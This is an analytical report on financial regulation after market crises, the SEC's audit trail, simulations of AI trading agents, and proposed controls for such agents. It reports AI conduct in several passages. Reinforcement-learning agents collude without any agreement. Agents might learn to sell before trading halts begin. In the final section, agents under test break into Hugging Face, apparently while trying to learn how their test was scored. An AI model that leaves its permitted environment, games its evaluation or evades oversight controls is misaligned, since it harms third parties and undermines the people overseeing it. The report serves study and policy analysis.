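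The audit trail would still lack the most important evidence from 2010. It covers shares and options, which the SEC regulates, but not futures, which the CFTC regulates. The large sell order of 6 May and Navinder Sarao's spoofing were both in futures. Investigators of a similar crash would again have to combine records from two regulators' markets.

Costs have been the main source of conflict. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the figures.

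| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual cost, as the SEC estimated in 2016 | about $55.8 million |
| First approved budget for 2025 | over $248 million |
| Budget for 2026 | about $156 million |
| Records a year, as the plan expected in 2016 | about 14.6 trillion |
| Records in 2024 | 154 trillion |

The system was receiving about ten times as many records as its designers had planned for, largely because trading and quoting had grown so much.

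For years the exchanges funded the system by lending money to the company that runs it, while they argued with brokers about who should repay the loans. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that, according to the industry body SIFMA, would have put more than 80% of the cost on brokers (CFO Brew, *SEC approves funding proposal for CAT*, 2023). A federal appeals court threw the plan out in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the system's cost for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents went back to court the same month.

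The SEC has also reduced the data the system holds. In February 2025 it let the operators stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American customers, and in January 2026 it removed the requirement to collect customer information altogether. Supporters cited privacy and the risk of hacking. Crenshaw compared the change to wiping fingerprints from a crime scene. An anonymous code still links each customer's orders, so investigators can see a suspicious pattern, but they have to ask brokers separately who the customer is, which will slow investigations more than prevent them.

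The loss of older records may matter more. To save money, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete all data older than three years. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. If someone manipulated shares in the same way and went unnoticed for as long, the linked record of the orders might no longer exist.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the audit trail. It would repeal the 2012 rule, require exchanges and brokers to report much the same data to the SEC, and pay its own costs with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains the proposal by noting that the system is hard to manage because it has 29 owners, and that most of those who commented earlier in the year wanted the SEC in charge. Brokers and their customers would probably still pay indirectly, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the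 exchanges. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

This history only partly fits Coffee's theory. The audit trail lost data and money, but the SEC has decided to keep it, and the complaints about its cost were justified. Direct SEC control would end the quarrel between the audit trail's owners, but it would also make the system depend on funding from Congress, which would give opponents another way to weaken it.

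### What the process needs

Other industries also write rules after disasters, with uneven results. Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) traces the practice to nineteenth-century mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera. *Policy shock*, by Balleisen and his colleagues, compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. One of those colleagues, Wiener (2014), concluded that crises "sometimes" lead to new rules, and are more likely to when they surprise people and have identifiable victims and someone to blame. He suggested that an accident may seem more scandalous in a safer society, so a good safety record can make the reaction to the next accident stronger.

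Oil spills show that rules based on the last disaster can fail to cover the next one. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls. This rule is a damage limit, because a double hull reduces the spill whatever caused the ship to run aground. But it doesn't apply to wells, and in 2010 a well under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a much larger spill.

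Whether a crisis leads to a rule, and whether the rule works, depends partly on whether any authority has power over the whole problem. The United States never created the single cross-market agency that the Brady report recommended. The effects of that gap included currency trades that nobody could cancel in 2010 and futures halts that came a minute late in March 2020. Even an authority with enough power may not use it. The SEC could have brought large brokers like Knight under Regulation SCI, but it withdrew its plan to do so in 2025.

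Regulators also need a common record of events and an agreed diagnosis, but mainly to write rules aimed at a specific cause. They introduced the market-wide halts of 1988 and the single-share pause of 2010 without either. Rules that limit damage therefore suit the weeks after a crisis, when information is scarce, and rules aimed at a cause are better left until the investigation is finished.

By then public attention has usually moved on. An expiry date can partly make up for this, because somebody has to return to the rule even if voters no longer care. But if the rule is expensive, an expiry date favours the industry, because the rule ends unless someone acts to renew it. The audit trail took 12 years to build after its adoption, and it would probably not have survived a renewal vote after five or six.

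*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) considers how governments can learn more from crises and proposes, among other things, a permanent body of experts to investigate them. Aviation has such bodies in many countries. In the United States, the agency that investigates air accidents is separate from the one that writes the safety rules. Financial markets have no equivalent. President Reagan's task force on the 1987 crash was temporary, and in 2010 the SEC and the CFTC investigated the failure of markets that they themselves regulated. An outside investigator would have had less reason than the SEC's chair to treat the findings as support for the agency's early fixes.

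## Simulations and experiments with AI traders

A rule can't target the cause of a failure until investigators have found that cause, and there have been few failures of AI trading agents to investigate. The agents are no longer rare, though, and by September 2026 the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). Because there are so few real failures, researchers put agents into simulated markets and look for failures there.

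AI agents might add three failure modes that existing rules do not address. Many agents might sell at once because they run on the same model or read the same news. Agents might learn behaviour that nobody programmed, such as collusion. They might also learn the threshold that triggers a trading halt and trade before the market reaches it. All three have human precedents. For example, portfolio insurers sold together in 1987, and traders apparently rushed to trade before the market reached China's halt thresholds in 2016. But AI agents could do these things faster, from many more accounts, and without anyone intending it.

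### Safeguards in published trading agents

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs for trading agents published since 2023. In each, a language model takes in market information and proposes trades. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the model to answer, and none described an agent that both recorded where a piece of news came from and looked for a second source before acting on it.

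Seven of the teams had released their code, and none of the seven programs used anything outside the model to enforce a limit on losses or positions. The paper on one design, QuantAgent, described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contained neither.

Waiting for the model can take minutes. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, and found that a typical decision took more than 240 seconds even in its fastest configuration. Knight Capital's router built up about $590 million of unwanted positions in four minutes, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate.

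The seven programs are research prototypes that cannot send orders to an exchange, and a company that connects one to a brokerage account may add its own limits. In the United States, the broker must also check the orders under the market access rule. But the rule's limits are meant to stop a customer from trading too much, and an agent selling 300 shares its owner already holds would easily stay within them. The danger Wang and Saxena had in mind comes from hundreds of such orders arriving together.

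### Many agents selling at once

Wang and Saxena gave three language models 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation the model owned 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. When there was no news, the models differed from one another. DeepSeek's model sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Google's Gemini sold after some falls, in up to a third of cases, and also bought when prices dipped. OpenAI's model never traded on price alone. When a headline reported an official investigation of the company, all three usually sold everything.

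Wang and Saxena then let up to 800 agents trade one stock for a simulated hour, following the choices the models had made. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes. The stock was worth $100 a share, and other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below that. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price therefore settles about $2.50 lower (200 ÷ 80). The price drop depends more on the speed of selling than on the total amount sold.

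The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that followed the DeepSeek model. In the first case, somebody sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the second, somebody sells 220,000 over five minutes, a case Wang and Saxena chose to resemble the flash crash.

| | Large sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
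| 400 agents, LULD pauses | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, each barred from trading after a 3% loss | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze on their orders | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within one minute, without any input from the model. It worked best, but it also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times because their own trades moved the price.

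LULD had no effect on the large sale and was only partly effective in the crash. In another 300 runs, 200 or 400 agents sold after a false news report. No trading pause began in any of them, even though the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The agents thought slowly, so their orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average price that sets the band fell too. This is a known weakness of bands that move with the price, and the agents exposed it by accident. The market-wide circuit breaker would help only if agents sold enough shares or index funds to push the whole index down to its trigger level.

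The loss limit worked because it only stopped an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each sale pushed other agents past their limits, so they sold too. Portfolio insurance led to the same kind of selling in 1987. A rule requiring every AI agent to have a stop-loss could cause the collapse it was meant to prevent.

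Wang and Saxena also repeated the test in 15 settings, and in all of them the agents deepened the crash by at least 3.5 percentage points. The fall grew to 35.9% when the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. A mixture of the three models reduced the fall to 12.8%, because a third of the agents did not sell in response to price. The result for the large sale was less robust. When other traders bought twice as much, the agents lowered the price by only 2.2%.

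The simulated share trades about as thinly as a small company's, and every agent owns it. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents reacting to the same false report still caused a crash in every run. Robinhood has about 100 times that many agent accounts, but 1,500 of them would have to hold the same share and follow the same model to match the simulation.

### Faults that pass between agents

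Agents can also harm one another directly when one relies on another's output or code. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a large group of agents that are linked in this way and share an underlying AI model. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve system but write in their own names.

In the model, a fault can travel across much of a network once the network has enough working links to reach the percolation threshold. Below that threshold, the fault dies out near where it started.

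Suppose each agent in a very large network has a 4% chance of passing a fault to each of 20 others. One faulty agent then causes 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak reaches about five agents on average before it ends. If the chance is 6%, each faulty agent causes 1.2 more. The fault then has roughly a 31% chance of taking off, and if it does, it reaches roughly 31% of all agents. The threshold is 5%, where each faulty agent causes exactly one more, so a small change near that rate can determine whether an incident is minor or large.

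Nagaraj and Lee identify two ways to keep a group on the safe side of the threshold. One is to divide the agents into segments with few links between them, and the other is to use agents different enough that a fault that breaks one does not break the next. If the fault in the example cannot affect half of an agent's 20 contacts, each faulty agent passes it to only 0.6 others on average, even at a 6% chance per contact, and the outbreak typically ends after two or three agents.

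Deference has the opposite effect, increasing average harm as agents follow one another more. If they defer more under stress, they move together even without a shared fault. A compromised agent may also persuade others through ordinary messages, so cutting only the technical links may not be enough.

None of this helps if the fault is in the shared model itself, because the fault then reaches every agent without using any links. If 1,000 agents each fail on one day in a hundred, independently of one another, about ten fail each day and almost never more than 25. If they fail together because of the shared model, all 1,000 fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other 99. The average is the same, but adding more agents does not make the worst day less severe. Nagaraj and Lee call this a floor that diversification cannot lower.

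They also find that the chance that irreversible harm eventually happens is the same under every system of monitoring and halting, including circuit breakers. Only measures taken beforehand change that chance, such as removing an agent's power to take the dangerous action or limiting how many agents depend on one model.

This conclusion follows largely from an assumption that no check can intercept the irreversible action. Some damage limits act in time. A functioning capital limit would have blocked Knight's orders before they reached an exchange, so in Nagaraj and Lee's terms it is closer to prevention than to a halt. Most mistaken share trades can also be undone, and exchanges cancelled the worst ones after the flash crash. The conclusion applies better to cryptocurrency transfers, which are final within seconds. The paper is preliminary, its figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee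 leave open how to fit the model to real markets.

### Collusion without an agreement

Other researchers study agents that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favor those that have earned the highest rewards. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several such programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although they did not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

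Traders can earn more if they all buy less, as a simplified example shows. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $102. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 50 cents, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 1,333 shares, the price rises to $101.33, and each earns about $889. If each buys only 1,000, the price stops at $101 and each earns $1,000. But either could then earn $1,125 by secretly buying 1,500 instead, so the restraint lasts only if something discourages cheating.

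Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that sustain collusion among the trading programs. In some markets the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which they hold back until the price suggests that somebody is trading heavily, and then trade heavily too. This happened when many investors largely ignored information and there was little random trading to obscure the price signal. In other markets the programs learned badly. They all gave up aggressive strategies too readily and so ended up trading cautiously.

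Price bands and halts would miss this collusion because it causes no sudden price move. In the example, it leaves the price 33 cents further from the share's true value. Ordinary investors would lose a little on many trades for as long as the behaviour lasted. Rules against manipulation are not an obvious remedy either, since spoofing, for instance, depends on what the trader intended. The damage seems unlikely to disable a market, but no existing limit would stop it from accumulating.

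### Runs on a simulated fund

Learning can also lead agents to hurt themselves. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave 30 AI agents one share each in an investment fund. Another 20 shares belonged to investors who never sold. Each agent could redeem its share (return it to the fund for $1) or stay until the fund's investments paid out. To raise $1, the fund had to sell assets worth $1.25, so every redemption left less for those who stayed.

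Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here W is the number of other agents that redeem, and θ is a number up to 1 that measures how sound the fund's investments are. If θ is 0.6, staying pays $1.20 when nobody else redeems, $1 when 20 others do, and about 79 cents when all 29 do. An agent should therefore stay only if it expects fewer than 20 others to leave. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is best. Between those values, economic theory allows either a full run on the fund or no run at all.

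Some of the experiments used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. After 500,000 training rounds, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher.

Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky. It now earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cared only about the average would not have changed its behaviour. The Q-learning agents, however, still ran on the fund when θ was below about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, staying paid $1.05 on average even if everyone else redeemed, and $1.60 if nobody did, but the agents redeemed for $1.

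This happened because of how the agents learned. After each round, an agent moved its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. If its estimate for staying is $1.60 and the fund fails five times in a row, the estimate falls to about 94 cents, less than the certain dollar from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, the chance of five failures in a row is about 1 in 3,000 for any one attempt, but much higher over hundreds of thousands of rounds. After such a run, the agent starts redeeming and no longer sees what staying would have paid. It also tries random actions less often as training goes on, so it rarely finds out that its estimate is too low. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

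In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter account for the ECB's research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) contrast the run with collusion. Colluding programs all gain from acting together, whereas the agents in the run all lose. In their tests, slower learning delayed the run, and smaller losses when the fund failed made a run less likely.

Agents built on a language model behaved differently when Anand and colleagues ran 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions. Making the fund risky hardly affected them. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, the copies made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. Agents that share a model therefore do not always act alike, at least when their instructions leave a question open.

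When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, all of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and their behaviour became predictable. Anand and colleagues present private information as a possible remedy for the disagreement, but it does not prevent runs. Their formula puts the threshold at about 0.57, so when θ is between 0.5 and 0.57 the agents still redeem from a sound fund because they expect others to do so.

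*Ex Machina* recommends circuit breakers as a safeguard that does not depend on the type of AI. The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test a halt. Existing share-market halts would not apply to this kind of fund, because investors redeem directly from it, not on an exchange. The equivalent would be a daily cap on withdrawals, which would limit a run whatever its cause but might also encourage investors to withdraw early, as the magnet effect suggests.

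Two other studies suggest that neither better models nor a greater variety of them would solve the problem. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in bank runs, in loans that lenders had to renew together, and in crowdfunding campaigns. Failures occurred across the models, and a remedy that helped one model could help another much less. Remedies worked when enough agents committed before the trouble became self-reinforcing. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets. Markets that mixed several models could behave in widely varying ways even without an outside shock. Variety makes it harder for one fault to spread, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model, but it does not guarantee stable prices.

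### Agents that learn where a halt begins

*Machine Spirits* also placed advanced models among traders who follow price trends. The models adapted their strategies to the other traders, and those that raised their own profits could make prices more volatile. An agent that adapts to other traders could presumably adapt to a trading rule too.

A direct test would have agents trade repeatedly in the same market with and without a halt, to see whether they begin to sell before the threshold. Wang and Saxena's simulation could not show whether they do, because it fixed each agent's responses in advance and the models' instructions did not mention the halt.

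Q-learning suggests how a magnet effect might arise. Suppose an agent holds a share through several pauses, and each time the price reopens lower. The agent lowers its estimate of the return from holding near the threshold and starts to sell whenever the price gets close. Having sold, it no longer learns how often prices recover after a pause. If many agents had the same experience, they would produce this effect without any of them reasoning about the rule. Market-wide halts are too rare for agents to learn this behavior from them, but LULD triggers thousands of trading pauses a year.

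Because the LULD band follows the price, an agent that had lost money in pauses could also learn to sell slowly enough to avoid them. The band would then not stop the selling, but slow selling would do less damage than sudden selling. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the crash reached 17.3% when agents did not divide their sales, 13.2% when each divided its sale into two orders, and 11.2% when each used four.

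Keeping thresholds secret would probably not work for long, because agents could estimate them from past pauses. A limit that stays fixed all session, such as an overnight band or the market-wide circuit breaker, is harder to avoid by selling slowly, although traders can still rush to sell as the price nears it.

### What a simulated market can show

A simulation can run the same crash twice, once with a rule and once without it. Wang and Saxena used the same random price movements and the same shock in both runs, so any difference between them came from the controls. Economists have never been able to make this comparison with market data from the halts of 1997 or 2020. The result still depends on the design of the simulated market, and the rule may work differently if real buyers don't behave like the simulated ones.

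Wang and Saxena's design largely determines whether a failure stays bounded. Their share is always worth $100, and the other traders always buy below that price, without running out of money or becoming too afraid to buy. Prices therefore usually recover. The simulation has no brokers that might go bankrupt and no clearinghouses waiting for payment, which were the main danger in 1987. It can measure how much deeper the agents make a crash, but not whether the financial system would survive it.

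The experiments also give agents more freedom than they may have in practice. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects most agents to work under human supervision and within fixed limits in the near term. Gong argues that the risk to the market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how similar they are, how directly their decisions become orders, and how much infrastructure they share. This argument is also based on a theoretical model, which Gong says the accompanying data do not validate as a whole.

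A language model may do well in a replay of a past crash because it read about the crash in its training data, and still be unable to handle a new one. Wang and Saxena saw signs of this in one of their three models. Tests can also go out of date quickly because developers replace the models. Most of the 15 published designs used versions of GPT-4, while the current code of TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default. A supervisor who relied on such tests would have to repeat them with each new model.

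## Rules for AI agents before and after the first incidents

Companies already let AI agents handle real money, and regulators have to decide which rules apply to these agents. Outside finance, AI agents have caused their first serious incidents, so the response can be compared with what authorities did after market failures.

### Trading agents for retail customers

In 2026 the brokers Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Webull and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began offering ordinary customers AI agents that can trade for them. Finder, a site that compares financial products, read the terms of all five and found that in every case the customer bears the loss if an agent makes a bad or unintended trade.

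| Service | What the terms say about errors | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Customer takes all the risk, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents | Separate account that the customer funds, and a notification for each trade |
| Public | Customer must judge whether a strategy is suitable and check the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, with Composer | Customer makes the final decision on every trade | Customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
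| Coinbase | Customer takes full responsibility | Separate sub-account, with caps on capital and trade size |
| Webull | Customer must check orders and positions, and Webull accepts no liability | Agent connects to the main account |

The usual insurance, from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets go missing. It does not cover a trade that an agent should not have made at a solvent broker.

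The separate accounts at Robinhood and Coinbase limit how much a customer can lose. A customer who puts $2,000 into one can lose at most $2,000, provided the agent cannot borrow. At Webull, a fault could affect everything in the main account. Separate accounts do not protect the market, however. If 20,000 customers each have $2,000 in the same small company's shares and their agents all sell at once, the market still has to absorb $40 million of selling.

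In February, a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which had no limit on its transfers, meant to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent everything it had, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". A cap of, say, $100 per transfer would have prevented almost all of the loss, whatever caused the error. The bot was not connected to a broker, so no broker's checks applied.

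The terms also affect who has a reason to look for faults. Knight Capital had not connected its limits to its router, even though its own money was at risk. A broker whose customers bear the losses has less reason to look for faults in their agents, although the SEC can fine it for breaking the market access rule. Customers have the strongest reason to look, but most cannot inspect the software.

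FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, warned in its 2026 report that an AI agent could harm the investor if its reward function, the measure it learns to maximise, is badly designed. FINRA expects firms to supervise AI agents under its existing rules, which apply to any technology. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent decides on a trade, and whether a broker's duties still apply when another company's AI places the order. Finder had found no public reply from the SEC when it published its comparison.

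### What central banks and regulators have said

In the speech that the Bank of England published on 30 June 2026, Breeden argued that supervisors concerned with financial stability now have to ask whether anyone can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm can use its models well. She named three possible remedies. Authorities could check that markets are resilient enough to cope with agents, agents' goals could include public objectives such as stability, or guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

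Breeden presented these as ideas to explore. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on simulations that should show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Researchers could use such simulations to study a problem with a market-wide kill switch. If it stopped only AI agents, including those that were buying, it would remove a large group of traders at once and could make prices collapse, as the firms' own safety stops did in the flash crash.

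On 26 February 2026, Europe's securities regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for national supervisors that gives more detail on existing rules for algorithmic trading (ESMA 2026). It covers the checks firms make before sending orders, testing, governance and the use of outside suppliers, and it touches on AI. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any single feature of an order, even when people intervene. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades does not count.

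A language model might suggest selling 5,000 shares at €20, and an employee might read the suggestion and click to approve it. ESMA's supervisory briefing still treats this as algorithmic trading if the model chose the price, so the firm cannot avoid the rules by adding human approval. But the briefing creates no new duties. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding and that supervisors need not explain why they depart from it. The briefing may still matter, because European supervisors had been applying the rules on order checks in different ways.

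Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed AI's implications for financial stability in Milan on 16 November, speaking for himself rather than for the Fed's board (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). He said traders who rely on a few models trained on similar data could react to news in the same way, and a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt the market more widely, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported. As far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI for autonomous trading on a large scale.

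Barr's more immediate concern was that large banks had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts, with no way to check that the customers had agreed. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common this is. He also warned that legitimate agents could cause a bank run within minutes, because they could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move money immediately.

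A bank depends on most of its customers not moving their money on the same day. A bank that holds $20 billion of deposits and can raise $4 billion in a day can easily meet ordinary withdrawals. But if agents control a quarter of the deposits and all withdraw them in response to the same signal, the bank owes $5 billion and is $1 billion short, perhaps before its managers have met. Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to flee a weak bank, but it doesn't stop agents from moving deposits to earn a higher rate, which many people would not bother to do themselves for a few hundred dollars a year.

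In a survey in the Fed's *Financial Stability Report*, published three days before Barr's speech, 87% of 23 respondents named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The figure is a poor measure of concern about trading agents, because respondents were also thinking of cyberattacks and of AI companies' debts and share prices. But the report did warn that similar models could lead many firms to make similar trades at the same time during periods of stress.

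### Whether a person can approve every action

Regulators disagree about how much they can rely on people to approve what agents do. Barr wants strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. Breeden thinks keeping a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. Finder advises customers to keep manual approval turned on where a broker offers it, although this loses much of the speed that makes an agent useful.

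The two positions may be compatible if a customer can consent in advance to a narrow class of actions. For example, a customer might allow an agent to spend up to $150 a week at one supermarket, and the bank's computers could check each payment against that permission. Every payment would then have proof of consent without anyone having to press a button. The bank would reject a payment of $151 or a payment to another shop. This would also limit the damage equally well whether the cause was a software error, a misunderstood instruction or a thief.

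The bank still has to know whose agent it is dealing with. *Distributional AGI Safety* by Tomašev and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, would require every agent to have an unforgeable identifier, registered in a central directory and linked to its legal owner. The owner would also answer for any agents that their agent created. Breeden said one practical obstacle is that AI companies and payment firms are each developing their own systems for agents and may end up with closed networks. She also said that regulators and industry have yet to settle who pays when an agent makes a wrong or fraudulent payment. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should change.

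### Limits proposed in advance

Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers that would respond to signs such as a surge in transactions between agents. Unlike the five-minute pause in a single share, these halts would have no fixed length. Full activity would resume only after a person or system had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This suits a fault that does not end by itself, like Knight's. But if agents had taken over payments or deliveries, a halt prolonged by slow analysis could do more harm than the fault.

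Certified human overseers would have the power to step in, and some automated systems might get it too because they react faster. Stopping one agent might not be enough, since it may have passed parts of its work to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a record of every task an agent has delegated, so that an overseer can stop those too. They would also divide the economy into separate sub-markets with controlled links between them, for much the same reason that Nagaraj and Lee favour segments. They would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents.

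Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single measure to be enough, and they rely on several layers whose failures are largely unrelated. Suppose a system has four layers, and each misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose in one event in 100 the same flaw disables every layer, for example because all the monitors run on the same AI model as the agents. Then at least one event in 100 gets through, which is at least a hundred times as many. Nobody has measured how often such shared flaws occur. The plan is for a future network, and they say people would first have to build and test prototypes, starting with narrow uses.

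*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, addresses more directly who could operate such controls. It distinguishes three settings by how much common authority exists over the agents.

| Setting | Example | Who could stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The organisation itself |
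| Several organisations share agreed rules | A marketplace where many firms' agents trade | The marketplace, as far as its rules allow |
| No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the open internet | Nobody with power over all of them |

Stock exchanges belong to the second setting, so a price band can apply to every order. A firm can set similar limits inside its own systems without anyone's permission. But the open internet has no equivalent of the exchange, so an agent halted in one place can carry on in another.

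The Australian report's compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect applies to every covered action, so it needs no trigger. If payments wait ten minutes and a fault begins at 9:30, no faulty payment leaves until 9:40, and an owner who notices at 9:38 can cancel them all. If nobody is watching, the delay only postpones the loss. Early warnings did not help Knight because nobody acted on them. Delays therefore depend on monitoring, and the Gradient Institute warns that agents may coordinate in ways monitors cannot see, that human overseers may be overwhelmed, and that some monitoring methods rely on features of today's models that may not last.

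A firm whose agent waits ten minutes to sell will also often get a worse price than one whose agent does not, so firms are unlikely to accept long trading delays unless all of them have to. Delays seem better suited to payments or software changes, where a few minutes usually matter less.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who would operate it | What remains untested |
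|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt or kill switch for AI trading | A meltdown that faulty models cause, with no number attached | Presumably exchanges or regulators | Whether stopping agents would remove needed buyers |
| Tiered circuit breakers | Unusual growth in transactions, use of resources or creation of tools | Certified overseers and automated systems | Trigger levels, restarting and the network itself |
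| Compulsory delays, with monitoring of all agents | Nothing for the delay, and a warning sign for cancellation | A firm or marketplace, but nobody on the open internet | Whether monitors would notice a fault in time |
| Consent checks and limits on each agent | An action outside the customer's permission | Banks and brokers | Whether different companies' systems would recognise one another's agents |

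The last proposal is closest to existing practice, since banks already limit card payments and Coinbase caps its agents' trades. It doesn't require a theory of how agents behave together, but it does the least to address many agents acting at once.

Breeden also asked whether, in case prevention fails, important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. Another model is Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme, under which one bank can provide another's basic services during a disruption. She was thinking mainly of cyberattacks by people using AI tools, but such backups would help whatever caused the disruption, much as the recovery duties in Regulation SCI do.

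### The break-in at Hugging Face

These plans were still proposals when AI agents caused a serious incident outside finance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's response therefore cannot have ended the attack, though Hugging Face's own defences may have. As in the 1987 crash, the incident stayed limited even though no rule had been written for that kind of failure.

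The explanation came faster than after the flash crash, when investigators needed almost five months. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. One fix for that cause would be to change the scoring so that agents gain nothing by investigating it, but this would not stop an agent that left its test environment for another reason.

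OpenAI and other companies instead stopped some of their work, promised outside checks or both. The table sets their responses beside two state laws.

| Response | Status | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Voluntary | Temporary damage limit |
| Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity tests of its models and pauses riskier training, announced 31 August | Voluntary | Partly cause-specific, since its own incidents began in such tests |
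| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, September | Voluntary | Oversight, neither type |
| OpenAI pauses use of tools by its most capable models, late September | Voluntary | Damage limit |
| White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, 29 September | Voluntary | Oversight, neither type |
| California's law on reporting serious AI incidents, in force since January 2026 | Binding, but older than the incident | Reporting, neither type |
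| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Binding, but older than the incident | Reporting, neither type |

Every response that came after the break-in was voluntary, and both binding laws were older, so none of them is a post-incident rule in the strict sense. Like trading halts, the companies' pauses work whatever the cause. But an exchange cannot decide on the day whether to apply the market-wide circuit breaker, while OpenAI chose when to pause and what to include. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would end its September pause once it was confident that it had more safeguards, so the company also decides when the halt ends.

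The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). An outside auditor could still find gaps that a company's own staff had missed, as Knight's did. The closest market precedent is the SEC's old voluntary inspection programme, whose recommendations some exchanges did not properly act on.

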